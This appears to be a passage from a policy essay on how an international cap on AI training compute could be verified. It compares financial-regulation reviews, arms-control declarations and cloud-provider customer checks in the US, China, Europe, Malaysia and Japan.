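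Bank reviews are also too infrequent for a cap. Countries may go years between them, while a forbidden training run can be over in weeks. A bank regulator can tolerate some failures and improve the system gradually, but if the MIRI treaty's premise about superintelligence is right, even one missed run could be disastrous.

The United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force, which shows that rivals can accept common duties and outside reviewers. But the reviewers examine laws and procedures, and neither country has to give the other a list of its banks' customers. A similar body could therefore standardise identity checks for cloud computing without settling how rivals would share usage records. The arms-control treaties are closer models for sharing records, because their members declare what they have and let others check.

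Rivals might find it easiest to cooperate against customers whom neither wants to protect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that all countries share an interest in limiting the AI capabilities available to rogue actors. The United States and China could warn each other that a terrorist group was trying to rent chips, and neither would have to reveal anything about its own laboratories. Such warnings would help create channels for exchanging information, but they would not show either government how much computation the other was using.

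### Customer checks outside the United States

In 2023 Egan and Heim advised the United States to begin with countries that have many data centres. They mentioned Europe, which had about a quarter of the world's total, and Japan. They expected Japan to care more about the national security benefits than about public safety, and Britain to worry about the burden on business.

The 2026 rule has since created the clearest pressure for compatible checks. It gives any foreign data centre that wants American chips a reason to find out whether its customers have a Chinese parent company, even if its own government does not require this. American checks can spread quickly this way, but the providers answer to Washington, so their records are a poor starting point for a system that China is supposed to trust.

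Malaysia's export permits and its advice to avoid blacklisted companies help control hardware and particular customers, but they do not require cloud providers to report large training runs. The EU's AI Act is closer to what a cap would need because it counts training operations, but it places the duty to notify on developers rather than the companies that rent out the chips.

Chinese law requires many internet companies to verify users' real names, and cloud companies in mainland China ask their customers for identification. Chinese providers may therefore know at least as much about their customers' identities as American ones do. Beijing could use this information to help enforce a cap, but it would have to require providers to record how much computation each customer used and let foreign inspectors check the figures.
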